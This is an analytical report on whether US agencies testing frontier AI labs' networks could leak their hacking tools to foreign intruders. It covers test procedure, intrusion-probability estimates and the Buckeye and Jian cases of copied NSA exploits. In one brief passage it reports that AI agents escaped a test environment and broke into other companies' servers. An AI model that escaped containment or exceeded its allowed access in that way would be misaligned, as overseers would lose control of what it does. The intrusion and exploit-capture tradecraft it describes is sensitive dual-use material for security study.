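# The risk that government security tests of an already-compromised AI lab expose agency hacking tools

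## What a government test of an AI lab involves, and the argument for holding tools back

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable possessions because anyone who copies them has the model. Foreign intelligence services have an interest in breaking into these companies, and some researchers have proposed that US government agencies break in first, with the company's consent, to find the weaknesses. A group authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences is called a red team.

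An agency that tests an AI lab's security brings its own hacking tools into the lab's network. A rival foreign intelligence service may already be hiding there and may watch the test. The lab's security software may also record traces of the tools, and those traces may reach outsiders through industry channels for sharing warnings or through an employee. These risks are an argument for keeping the agency's best tools out of such tests. Separate authors have documented the parts of this argument, but no public document sets it out in full. No public record shows an agency using its best tools to test a frontier AI developer.

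### How a test proceeds

The company and the red team first agree on which systems the team may attack, by what means, and who inside the company will know about the test. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the rules for the most demanding tests cover who will know, because leaving the company's security staff uninformed realistically tests whether they would notice an attack. Uninformed staff have good reason to treat the agency's tools as an intruder's, and so to save copies and study them.

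The team then needs a way in. It may trick an employee into giving up a password, or it may use an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access. The most prized exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, because no fix for it exists yet. Once inside, the team installs an implant, software that maintains access and carries out commands. The implant receives these commands from a control server, a computer the team runs elsewhere, and sends back what it finds. The team then moves from the first machine to others until it reaches something worth stealing or damaging, or until the defenders stop it.

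The agency's tools are its exploits, implants, control servers and operators' working methods. Many of them are reusable. An agency may rely on the same zero-day or implant against targets abroad, so losing one inside an AI lab can damage operations unrelated to AI.

A test team would first try to reach the model's weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for labs, adds other targets, which are the research and software that would help a rival build comparable models, the inputs through which an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in a model, and the outputs from which a rival could reconstruct a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) focuses mostly on attackers planting hidden behaviour. The red team it describes would target training data, computing clusters and development pipelines, because an attacker who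 controls these can corrupt a model without stealing it.

How hard a test is depends on which attacker the testing team can imitate. The usual scale comes from the research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC). Banerjee and Aarne give rough sizes for the levels. An OC3 operation has about ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million. An OC4 operation has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and a budget close to $1 billion. A parallel scale ranks defences, and its top level, SL5, is security that could plausibly stop an OC5 operation.

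Thiergart and colleagues describe OC5 attackers as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". This is the reason to use an agency's best tools in a test. A red team limited to publicly known techniques can find many weaknesses, but if it failed to get in, that would not show that the lab could withstand an OC5 attacker.

That question is not yet pressing. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could bring a lab to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. The draft standard's task force is more hopeful and wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. On either timetable, a test held in the next year or two would take place on a network not built to keep out the best foreign intelligence services.

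### Testing the model and testing the network

News reports use "testing" and "red-teaming" for two different activities. In one, evaluators measure what a model can do or try to make it misbehave. In the other, testers attack the company that made the model, through its staff, laptops, servers and data centres. Evaluating a model may require only an account on the developer's service. Only an attack on the company's network puts an agency's exploits and implants where a hidden intruder could find them.

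The US government does a lot of model evaluation, much of it public. The main bodies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and much of the government's hacking, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST. The NIST centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

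The agencies' mandate comes largely from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to provide access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that officials had finished the voluntary framework on schedule.

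Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* lists three things "access" might mean: use through the company's own service, a copy inside a government environment, or use in security tests of classified networks. None of these involves breaking into the developer's systems. By December the NSA's role had grown, or at least become more visible. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

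VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of "red-teaming top models", which refers to attacks on the models, though a reader could easily take it to mean attacks on the labs. The NIST centre, CAISI, uses the word in the same way. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which participants attacked AI agents, with several frontier labs as partners. The government's October guidance for labs, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), also advises red-teaming, in this case of the controls that a developer puts around its own AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and its definition excludes actions that an adversary directs.

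A third activity, which can be confused with the other two, is the government's use of AI to test its own networks. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks.

There is little public information about government test attacks on the labs' own networks. The June order does not provide for them. Its closest provision is a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry's voluntary help, for finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A presidential memorandum from the same month directs security agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Congress also requires the NSA's director to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems, with a focus on theft and sabotage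 by states, according to a summary of the legislation by Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation. An agency could interpret either the memorandum or the legislation as a mandate to attack a lab's network, but it could also comply with both by sharing intelligence and reviewing designs.

The NSA promises a "hacker mindset" and partnerships with industry on its public page for the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, but the page does not mention testing a company's network. VandeHei writes that the labs secure and police themselves. The page's omission is weak evidence about whether the NSA runs such tests, because the agency would have good reasons to classify them.

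### Two proposals for sending agencies in

An earlier version of the idea appears in Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, which proposes a $250 million pilot to red-team how leading labs curate data and train models. Two 2026 papers include a role for the government's own hackers.

Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the test between two groups because few people have the skills for both parts. Teams from the US intelligence community would try to get into the lab's infrastructure. Private firms that specialise in attacking machine learning would then assume that an intruder had got in, and would try to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Ordinary red teams know networks but not machine learning, and the specialist firms may lack a state's operational skill. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third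 year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status.

The private firms would test isolated replicas of the lab's systems, because an attack on a live training run could ruin it. Banerjee and Aarne set no such condition for the intelligence teams, whose task is to get into the real infrastructure. They also do not specify which tools those teams would use, and the precedent they cite, a 1997 exercise, relied on publicly available ones. They propose classifying the results so that adversaries cannot use them as a roadmap, but they do not address keeping the testers' tools secret.

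Gekker and colleagues built their agenda from the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. One of its projects would have government cybersecurity agencies test lab defences, on the ground that these agencies have offensive capabilities and intelligence that private teams lack. They say commercial red teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, often at a high price, but "no commercial service can fully simulate" an OC5 state. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. Their claim about OC5 states is easier to believe, however, because they are conceding a limit of their own trade. They do not conclude that only an agency could run such a test. A red team could also receive simulated access in place of a real zero-day.

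Unlike Banerjee and Aarne, they recognize that the tools need protection. They write that such partnerships "must protect sensitive government tools and intelligence", as well as the lab's infrastructure, but do not say from whom or how.

Neither proposal considers that the lab may already be compromised when the agency's team arrives. The omission is odd in *AI Integrity*, which opens with such a scenario. In its imagined 2028, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, establish lasting access to a leading lab and poison the training data of its coding model. The company does not discover that the model is compromised until nine months after its release. If an intelligence team had tested that lab in the meantime, the operatives could have watched the team work. Banerjee and Aarne write in a note on foreign attackers that states have a limited stock of zero-days and may not want to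 "waste" them on lesser targets. The same scarcity applies to an agency deciding which ones to use in a test.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for holding back runs as follows.

1. The lab may host hidden access, an undetected foothold that a foreign service has in its systems.
2. The agency cannot rule this out before the test.
3. Tools used in the lab's network leave traces that others can collect.
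4. Whoever collects the traces can use them to detect the tools, copy them or attribute them to the agency.
5. The expected loss exceeds the value of what the test would teach.

Therefore the agency should withhold its best tools.

The first four premises are factual claims that evidence can support or weaken. The first is a matter of probability. The second depends on how well a compromise assessment, a search of a network for intruders who are already inside, works. The third and fourth are matters of degree. The address of a control server and a complete copy of an exploit are both traces, but the agency may lose an afternoon's work if the address is exposed and a capability that took years to build if the exploit is exposed.

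The fifth is a value judgement that depends partly on an estimate. Two officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much foreign intelligence to risk for a better-defended lab. They may also differ over whose losses and benefits to count. The agency bears most of the loss if its tools leak, while a good test benefits the company and everyone whom a stolen or sabotaged model would harm, so an agency deciding alone is likely to give heavy weight to protecting its tools.

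The first two premises matter less to the argument than they seem to, because they concern only one route to exposure, a foreign intruder who watches the test. Even if the agency somehow knew that the lab had no intruder, the lab's security software would still record what happens on each machine, the software's vendor might receive the records, and employees could still talk. The third and fourth premises hold without an intruder, and the agency would still have to weigh the fifth.

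The argument supports withholding only an agency's best tools, since the agency can still test a lab with ordinary ones. The fifth premise should therefore compare the possible loss with the *extra* knowledge that the best tools would bring. The argument is strongest where ordinary tools already get through, because the lab then has enough to repair and the best tools would add little. They would add the most at a lab that ordinary tools cannot enter. Such a lab is also somewhat less likely to have an intruder inside, though a service with OC5 resources might still have got in.

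## How likely it is that a lab already hosts hidden foreign access

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign intelligence service hiding in the network of a specialist AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or in the systems where a larger company builds its frontier models. The argument's first premise therefore depends on indirect evidence: confirmed break-ins at AI developers, confirmed state break-ins at comparable technology companies, and expert judgement. The experts address the question most directly, but outsiders can check little of what they rely on.

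Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, is not evidence of hidden access to a lab's network. Google regards distillation without permission as intellectual property theft, but people do it through legitimate routes such as the developer's public interface, as SecurityBrief UK notes in its account of Google's February 2026 threat report. They do not break into the developer's network, so they could not watch a security test there.

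### Break-ins at AI developers

In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's latest technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the break-in only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models, and executives believed that the culprit was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, Verdict (2024) reports. The case is therefore not evidence of state access, but it shows that a lab can keep a break-in from the public for fifteen months.

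Two incidents in 2026 also involved no foreign state. OpenAI's AI agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026). Later that year, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, with help from Anthropic's Claude model, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026). If a small security firm can reach a leading lab's code, an intelligence service probably can too.

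Google's threat analysts found that state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, at AI labs and elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). This shows that foreign services are interested, but not that they have gained access. Extortionists carried out the successful thefts that SiliconANGLE describes from the same research, taking models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies.

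### State break-ins at comparable organisations

Google's main example of a state group seeking AI research is UNC6508, its label for a Chinese-linked espionage group. The group's known victims are academic, medical and military research institutions in the United States and Canada. Between September 2023 and November 2025 it sought information on artificial intelligence, military strategy, drones and medical research, according to The Star's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the group stole passwords, took over an administrator's account and set up email rules that quietly forwarded selected messages. Google also suspects it of running AI models on its victims' cloud computers. Universities are usually easier to enter than AI labs,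 so these cases are better evidence of what the group wants than of whether it could get into a lab.

Microsoft and Google are closer comparisons. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had been reading the email of some senior executives and security staff since November 2023. The intruders first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that gave them access to sensitive data on its cloud servers. Google disclosed in 2010 that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property.

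The best-documented recent campaign involves an implant called BRICKSTORM. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. The victims included technology companies and firms that sell software as an online service. The intruders, whom Google links to China, read the email of developers and system administrators and downloaded whole collections of source code. Yoder and colleagues think the stolen material could help the intruders develop new zero-days.

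Like these victims, an AI lab writes valuable software, relies heavily on cloud services and employs developers with wide access. The cases make a state intrusion at a lab plausible, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed, because nobody publishes the number of technology companies that state services tried and failed to enter.

### What experts believe

The boldest public claim comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. In April 2025 they reported that all US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and that other powers have probably penetrated them too. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and people who had run state hacking operations. They do not name most of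 the interviewees, and they redacted parts of the public version.

One former defence official with long counterintelligence experience told the brothers that the labs were almost certainly "severely penetrated". In their earlier investigation, lab insiders had said that state hackers were regularly stealing model weights. A former OpenAI researcher said that two security holes, which together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model and copy it out, stayed open for months. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo reports that OpenAI told him the claims appeared outdated. He adds that the brothers heard of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but he does not identify the company or the attackers.

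None of this is forensic evidence, such as malware recovered from a lab's machines. Someone could have got in through the two security holes, but the claim that China probably knew of them is only an inference. A former OpenAI researcher thinks China has "probably penetrated" the company, but he says in the same passage that he is guessing about its executives' thinking.

"Penetrated" is also a broad word. The defence official's assessment appears in the paper's discussion of staff, not of computer networks, and he was concerned about compromise by foreign nationals. A recruited employee can pass on a research secret in conversation without giving anyone access to the company's systems. Even if the official is right about every lab, the first premise, which concerns hidden access to systems, could still be false for some of them.

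On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups but not capable states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises the story and includes Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but Anthropic had conceded much of the point in its own risk report in August. The report described state attackers who use new zero-days as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them. Because this admission goes against Anthropic's own interest, it is better evidence than an outside rating, though it doesn't show whether a state has already got in, only how easily one could.

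### How long intruders stay hidden

Hidden access matters only if the intruder still has it during the test. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model last year and left would not see the test, so the length of a typical stay matters as much as the number of break-ins.

Mandiant publishes the most widely used figures on how long intruders go undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days between break-in and detection across the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025. Many of those intruders were criminals, some of whom reveal themselves by demanding money. The median for espionage was 122 days. BRICKSTORM's operators went undetected for a mean of 393 days, but a few very long stays can raise a mean, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the medians. They stayed hidden so long partly because they favoured network appliances and similar equipment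 that cannot run ordinary endpoint detection software.

All these figures come from detected intrusions, so they omit intruders who left unnoticed or are still inside. Suppose that state hackers break into ten companies, and that investigators find six of the intrusions after four months each, while the other four have gone undetected for three years. The published average would be four months, even though the true average would be almost seventeen months and still rising.

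When Google published the 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM campaign, it also warned that companies might go on discovering traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The average could not include companies that had not yet found the intrusion. Even for known victims, the start of an intrusion can be hard to date. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, Kutscher notes, so the record of how the intruder got in is often gone by the time anyone looks.

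### From the evidence to a starting estimate

We can use the lengths of stay to turn a guess about the rate of break-ins into a rough probability that an intruder is inside. If states break into a lab at random times, on average once every three years, and each intruder stays 393 days, at least one will be inside about 30% of the time. If each stays 122 days, the figure is roughly 10%. The rate of one break-in every three years is invented, and it affects the answer as much as the length of stay does.

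There are good reasons to choose a low rate. No lab has confirmed a state intrusion of this kind. In February 2026 Google said it had not observed direct attacks by advanced state-type groups on frontier models or generative AI products, according to SecurityBrief UK, though Google later reported a rise in targeting that spring. The labs' security is also improving. Harris and Harris acknowledge some progress, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes how the labs are recruiting people who know how foreign services work. Many of the loudest warnings also come from people who sell or advise on security. For example, Strider, whose chief executive told reporters that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, sells intelligence about such threats.

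The case for a high rate is that AI labs are valuable targets, and because they replace their models often, a foreign intelligence service has reason to stay after its first theft. Anthropic says that no lab can reliably stop a state that uses new zero-days, and foreign services have broken into companies with larger security teams. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against hidden access. If the public had only a 10% chance of hearing about a hidden intruder by now, hearing nothing would lower a 30% estimate to 28%.

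The public evidence does not justify calling hidden foreign access to a lab's systems either almost certain or a remote possibility. An agency planning a test would be careless to assume that the network was free of intruders. The calculations below use a probability of 30% as an illustration, but an official with access to secret intelligence might reasonably start much higher or lower.

### What a compromise assessment can establish

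An agency could search the lab for intruders before it starts testing. In such a search, called a compromise assessment, investigators usually scan machines and backups for known malicious programs and check activity records for behaviour that legitimate users would rarely produce.

To find BRICKSTORM, Yoder and colleagues recommend that investigators first list every device, including appliances that the security team does not normally monitor, and scan the files and backups of those appliances. Investigators then look for signs of intrusion, such as an appliance contacting an unfamiliar internet address, a program reading many employees' mailboxes, or somebody copying the virtual machine that holds the company's passwords.

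If investigators find no intruder, they have established only that they saw no sign of one on the devices they examined, in the period the records cover, using the checks they ran. They can miss an intruder because an appliance was forgotten or logs have expired. Lists of known malicious files and addresses are also of limited help, because Mandiant had not seen BRICKSTORM's operators reuse either from one victim to another. In several cases the intruders had removed their program from the live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups.

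The intruder may also notice the search. At one company, the operators installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. An assessment that ended before that date would have found no suspicious traffic from that copy. This is also the clearest public sign that such intruders watch what defenders do, which would put an agency's tools at risk.

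Unlike a commercial investigator, an intelligence agency can also draw on its spying against the rival service. It might find the lab's documents in that service's possession or learn which companies the service's hackers are targeting. Either discovery could confirm a breach before anyone searched the lab's network. Finding nothing would again prove little, because the agency sees only part of what its rivals do.

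### How much a clean result changes the estimate

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a lab has a hidden foreign intruder. The size of the drop depends on the starting probability and on the share of such intruders the search would find. Suppose the starting probability is 30%, and the search finds half of intruders and never reports one who is not there. Out of 100 such labs, 70 have no intruder and get a clean result. Of the 30 that have one, the search finds 15 and misses 15. So 15 of the 85 clean results are wrong, and a lab with a clean result still has about an 18% chance of having an intruder. If the search finds 90% of intruders, it misses only 3 of the 30, and the remaining chance is 3/73, or about 4%.

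In general, if p is the starting probability and s is the share of intruders that the search finds, the probability after a clean result is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). The table applies the formula to a range of starting estimates. Its last row uses 95%, the bottom of the range that US intelligence analysts normally call "almost certain".

| Starting estimate | Search finds 20% | Search finds 50% | Search finds 90% |
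|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

Someone who accepts Harris and Harris's claim, and takes it to mean hidden access to systems, should therefore still expect an intruder even after an excellent search finds nothing. For someone who initially puts the chance of an intruder at 10%, the same result nearly removes the concern.

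The weakest part of the calculation is s, which nobody can measure directly because that would require counting the intruders that searches miss. Investigators could plant harmless imitation intruders and see how many a search finds, but the result would apply only to real intruders who hide equally well. Repeating the search helps if the second team looks in different places. If two independent searches, each able to find half of all intruders, both found nothing, a 30% estimate would fall to about 10%. A second team using the same methods and the same incomplete logs might add almost nothing.

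Using a single value for s also hides the fact that more skilled intruders are harder to find. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance of an ordinary state intruder, whom the search would find four times out of five, and a 10% chance of an elite one, whom it would find one time in ten. After a clean result, the total falls to about 16%. The chance of an ordinary intruder drops to about 5%, but the chance of an elite one rises slightly, to about 11%. Any remaining intruder is therefore probably an elite one, the kind best able to recognise and use an agency's tools.

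These figures support the second premise unless the starting estimate is already small. A good search can considerably reduce the chance of a hidden intruder, but the agency cannot be confident that the search has done so.

### Access to the company and a view of the test

If there is an 18% chance that an intruder is somewhere in the company, the chance that a rival can watch the test is lower, because the intruder may not have access to the systems being tested. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum in 2023, for example, did not get into the systems where the company trains its models. A spy with the same access might have read employees' messages about a strange intrusion, but would not have seen the agency's tools.

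An intruder can see much more of a network from some machines than from others. BRICKSTORM's operators often targeted the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, from which they could make full copies of other machines. Kutscher describes intruders on network devices who captured the data and passwords passing through those devices. An intruder in either place might observe part of a test without accessing the machine the testers are attacking.

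If one hidden intruder in three had a useful view of the systems under test, the 18% would fall to 6%. Nobody has measured that share either, and it depends on the test as well as the intruder. A red team that starts on an ordinary employee's laptop and works towards the model weights crosses much of the company's network, so it has more chances to encounter an intruder. A team that starts inside an isolated training cluster has fewer, unless the intruder has already reached the cluster.

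## How an intruder or insider could capture the tester's tools

A foreign intruder who can observe a test can gain four things from it. The least valuable is the knowledge that somebody else is breaking in, which lets the intruder go quiet until the test is over. Learning to recognise the tool is harder, because the intruder must record enough distinctive detail to identify it elsewhere, for example on a ministry's computers in its own country. The intruder could also obtain a working copy of the program, which the rival service could then run against its own targets. Without a copy, the rival's engineers may still be able to rebuild the tool if they record its effects closely enough to write a program that does the same job.

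How much the intruder gains depends on where in the company's systems they are hiding. Four positions matter here: a device that carries network traffic, the machine the testers attack, the central store of activity logs, and staff mailboxes.

### One test from entry to exit

Suppose an agency team tries to reach a lab's model weights from the internet. It has a zero-day, an implant and a rented control server, and most of the lab's security staff do not know about the test.

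The team first sends the exploit to a server that employees use to connect from home. An intruder on a network device can record the incoming data and will have the exploit if it isn't encrypted. An intruder on the server can see more, because the exploit has to take effect there and the server's memory will briefly hold the team's code. The log store may receive only a line showing that a program restarted. Staff email contains nothing about the attack yet, although weeks earlier it may have contained the negotiations over the test.

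Next the team installs its implant. Someone watching the network sees a block of code arrive. Someone who controls the server can copy the implant from the disk, or from memory if the team never writes it to disk. The log store may receive the implant's fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file's contents that identifies the file without revealing those contents. If security software flags the file, it may email an alert to staff.

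The implant then contacts its control server. Encryption can hide the commands from an intruder on the network, but not the server's address or the timing and volume of the traffic. The attacked machine must be able to read the commands, so an intruder on that machine can read them too. Logs usually record the server's address and the time of contact, so a rival could reconstruct the contact weeks later.

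To get from this server to the weights, the team steals an administrator's password and moves through several machines. This is probably the most exposed stage, because each move creates traffic inside the company and takes the team onto another machine where an intruder may be waiting. An intruder who can read the log store gets the best view of the whole route, because it gathers records from machines the intruder has never entered. By now the defenders may have noticed something, and their emails would show which machines they suspect and what they have found there. A rival might well be reading the security team's email already, as the Russian intruders at Microsoft did.

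When the team reaches the model weights, it copies a small harmless file to prove its access, removes its implants and leaves. Removing the implants does not affect any copies an intruder has already made, and the lab's logs may still contain traces. The implants may also survive in old backups, as BRICKSTORM did. The team's report then goes into the company's email or document store.

| Position | Notice the test | Recognise the tool | Recover a working copy | Rebuild it from traces |
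|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network device | Likely | If the traffic has a distinctive pattern | If the code arrives unencrypted, or the intruder has the key | Possible for a skilled service |
| Attacked machine | Likely | Likely | Possible while the tool is on disk or in memory | Possible |
| Central log store | If the records show something unusual | From fingerprints, addresses and behaviour | Only if the store also keeps suspicious files | Unlikely, because logs describe actions and omit the code |
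| Staff email | Once managers or defenders write about it | If analysts describe the tool | If someone attaches a sample | Unlikely without a detailed technical report |

The entries for the log store and email are inferences from how companies use them. In the public cases where one state obtained another's tools, it appears to have obtained them from recorded traffic, attacked machines or control servers.

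### What encryption and memory-only tools protect

Encryption helps most against an intruder on a network device, who sees only scrambled data. It helps much less on the attacked machine, because a computer can run a program only in decrypted form. An intruder with full control of the machine can wait until the program decrypts itself. The tester's end of the connection is also a weak point. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) argue in *Walking in your enemy's shadow* that even strong encryption protects an operation only as well as the operators protect their keys, which are probably stored in an automated system and may even be on an attack server that faces the internet. A rival who can break into that system can take the keys instead of breaking the encryption.

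Recorded traffic can also become readable later. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An agency that uses the newer standards is at less risk, but it cannot retrieve older traffic that a rival has already recorded.

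Some tools run only in memory, which a computer clears when it restarts. One example is DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a hidden means of access to a machine) that researchers link to the NSA. It wrote nothing to the hard drive and disappeared on a restart, according to CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019). An investigator who arrived the next day might have found nothing, but someone already recording the traffic or the memory could have captured it, and a Chinese group apparently did.

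Developers can also vary a tool so that capturing it once is less useful. ProjectSauron, an espionage toolset from an unidentified source, ran in memory, and its developers apparently automated changes to file names, server names and other details for each operation. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu say that a list of such details from one victim would not reveal the tool on another victim's machines. Memory analysis could still reveal it, and so could detection rules written by someone who had studied the code closely.

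### Buckeye and the captured traffic

The Chinese group that used DoublePulsar is known as Buckeye or APT3. The backdoor came from the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking team that researchers widely believe is part of the NSA. In August 2016 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing Equation Group tools, and in April 2017 it released a large collection that included DoublePulsar. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that Buckeye was using a variant of the backdoor about a year before that release.

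Symantec, a security company, dates Buckeye's earliest known use of the tools to 31 March 2016, when it attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It delivered the backdoor with a program called Bemstour, which exploited two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, after Symantec reported it. Attackers used an improved version of Bemstour in Hong Kong in September 2016, and used Bemstour again in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam in 2017. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But someone kept using the tools until at least September 2018.

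Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the version that the Shadow Brokers published. It contained code for newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original developers might have written. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which the Shadow Brokers also published. Symantec inferred that Buckeye had obtained only a few of the tools.

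Symantec gave three possible explanations for how Buckeye got the Equation Group tools. Buckeye might have engineered its own version from traces in captured network traffic, perhaps after observing an Equation Group attack. It might have stolen the tools from a poorly secured Equation Group server, or a rogue member or associate of the group might have leaked them. Symantec thought the technical evidence supported theft from a server and a leak less than the first explanation, but it concluded that the origin "remains unknown".

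Later in 2019 Lechtik and Grossman, two researchers at another security company, Check Point, analyzed Bemstour and found signs that its developers had worked from a recording (*UPSynergy*, 2019). The program attacks a Windows service for sharing files, to which computers send messages in a set format. Bemstour's developers assembled these messages by hand instead of using an existing software library, and they filled many fields with fixed values, including identifiers that would normally differ from one connection to the next. The program also contained unused message fragments, with identifiers close in number to the ones it did use, and what looked like the names of a computer and its user. Developers who copied pieces out of a recorded exchange could easily leave such remnants behind.

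Lechtik and Grossman also saw signs that Buckeye did not have the Equation Group's actual exploits. One of those exploits, EternalRomance, worked mostly on Windows 7 and older systems. To reach newer ones, the Equation Group had combined it with another flaw it already knew. Buckeye also reached newer systems, but it used a zero-day it had found itself, which it would not have needed if it had the originals.

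Buckeye appears to have rebuilt the exploit but copied the backdoor. Lechtik and Grossman think it reused most of DoublePulsar's code unchanged and added its own disguise. Symantec had tentatively credited a layer of disguise to DoublePulsar's original developers, so the two analyses may disagree about who wrote it. A single recording could have supplied the material for both the exploit and the backdoor, if the Equation Group's exploit had sent the backdoor over the network. DoublePulsar's operators also sent the key for unscrambling later code over the same connection, so anyone who had recorded the whole exchange had the key too.

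The firmest of these conclusions is that Buckeye used the backdoor before the leak, since it rests on dated attacks. CERT-EU, which protects the computers of EU institutions, noted in May 2019 that no other source had backed up Symantec's report, but Check Point's analysis has since supported it. Buckeye probably worked from recorded traffic, though Lechtik and Grossman call this speculation backed by evidence and admit they cannot prove it beyond doubt.

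Where Buckeye made the recording is the least certain part of the account, and it matters most for a test at an AI lab. Lechtik and Grossman think it was probably on a Chinese machine that Buckeye was monitoring when the NSA attacked it, which would mean the Chinese were watching a network on their own side. The less likely alternative is that Buckeye had earlier broken into someone else's machine and noticed another foreign service at work there. Only the alternative resembles a compromised lab, although rebuilding the exploit would have taken the same technical work in either case.

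That work was difficult. Buckeye's developers understood undocumented parts of several versions of Windows. Lechtik and Grossman estimate that the recording still saved the developers most of the resources needed to build the original, but a less capable service might have got nothing from it.

### Jian, an exploit copied from files

A second Chinese group got hold of an Equation Group exploit more directly. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), another Check Point study, examines an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a group called APT31. The exploit, which Check Point named Jian, gives an attacker already on a Windows machine full control of it. Jian closely matches EpMe, an Equation Group exploit that dates from 2013 or earlier and was among the tools in the April 2017 leak.

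Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that exploiting the flaw did not require. Both exploits arrange forged objects in memory the same way, although other arrangements would have worked. Both also use the same arbitrary values, including a two-character string that means nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

The differences suggest that APT31 did the copying. Jian includes code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe shares code with another Equation Group exploit that did work on Windows 2000, which explains where the useless code came from. In a message left in Jian, APT31's programmers also wrongly called the flaw an overflow. They seem to have reused code they did not fully understand.

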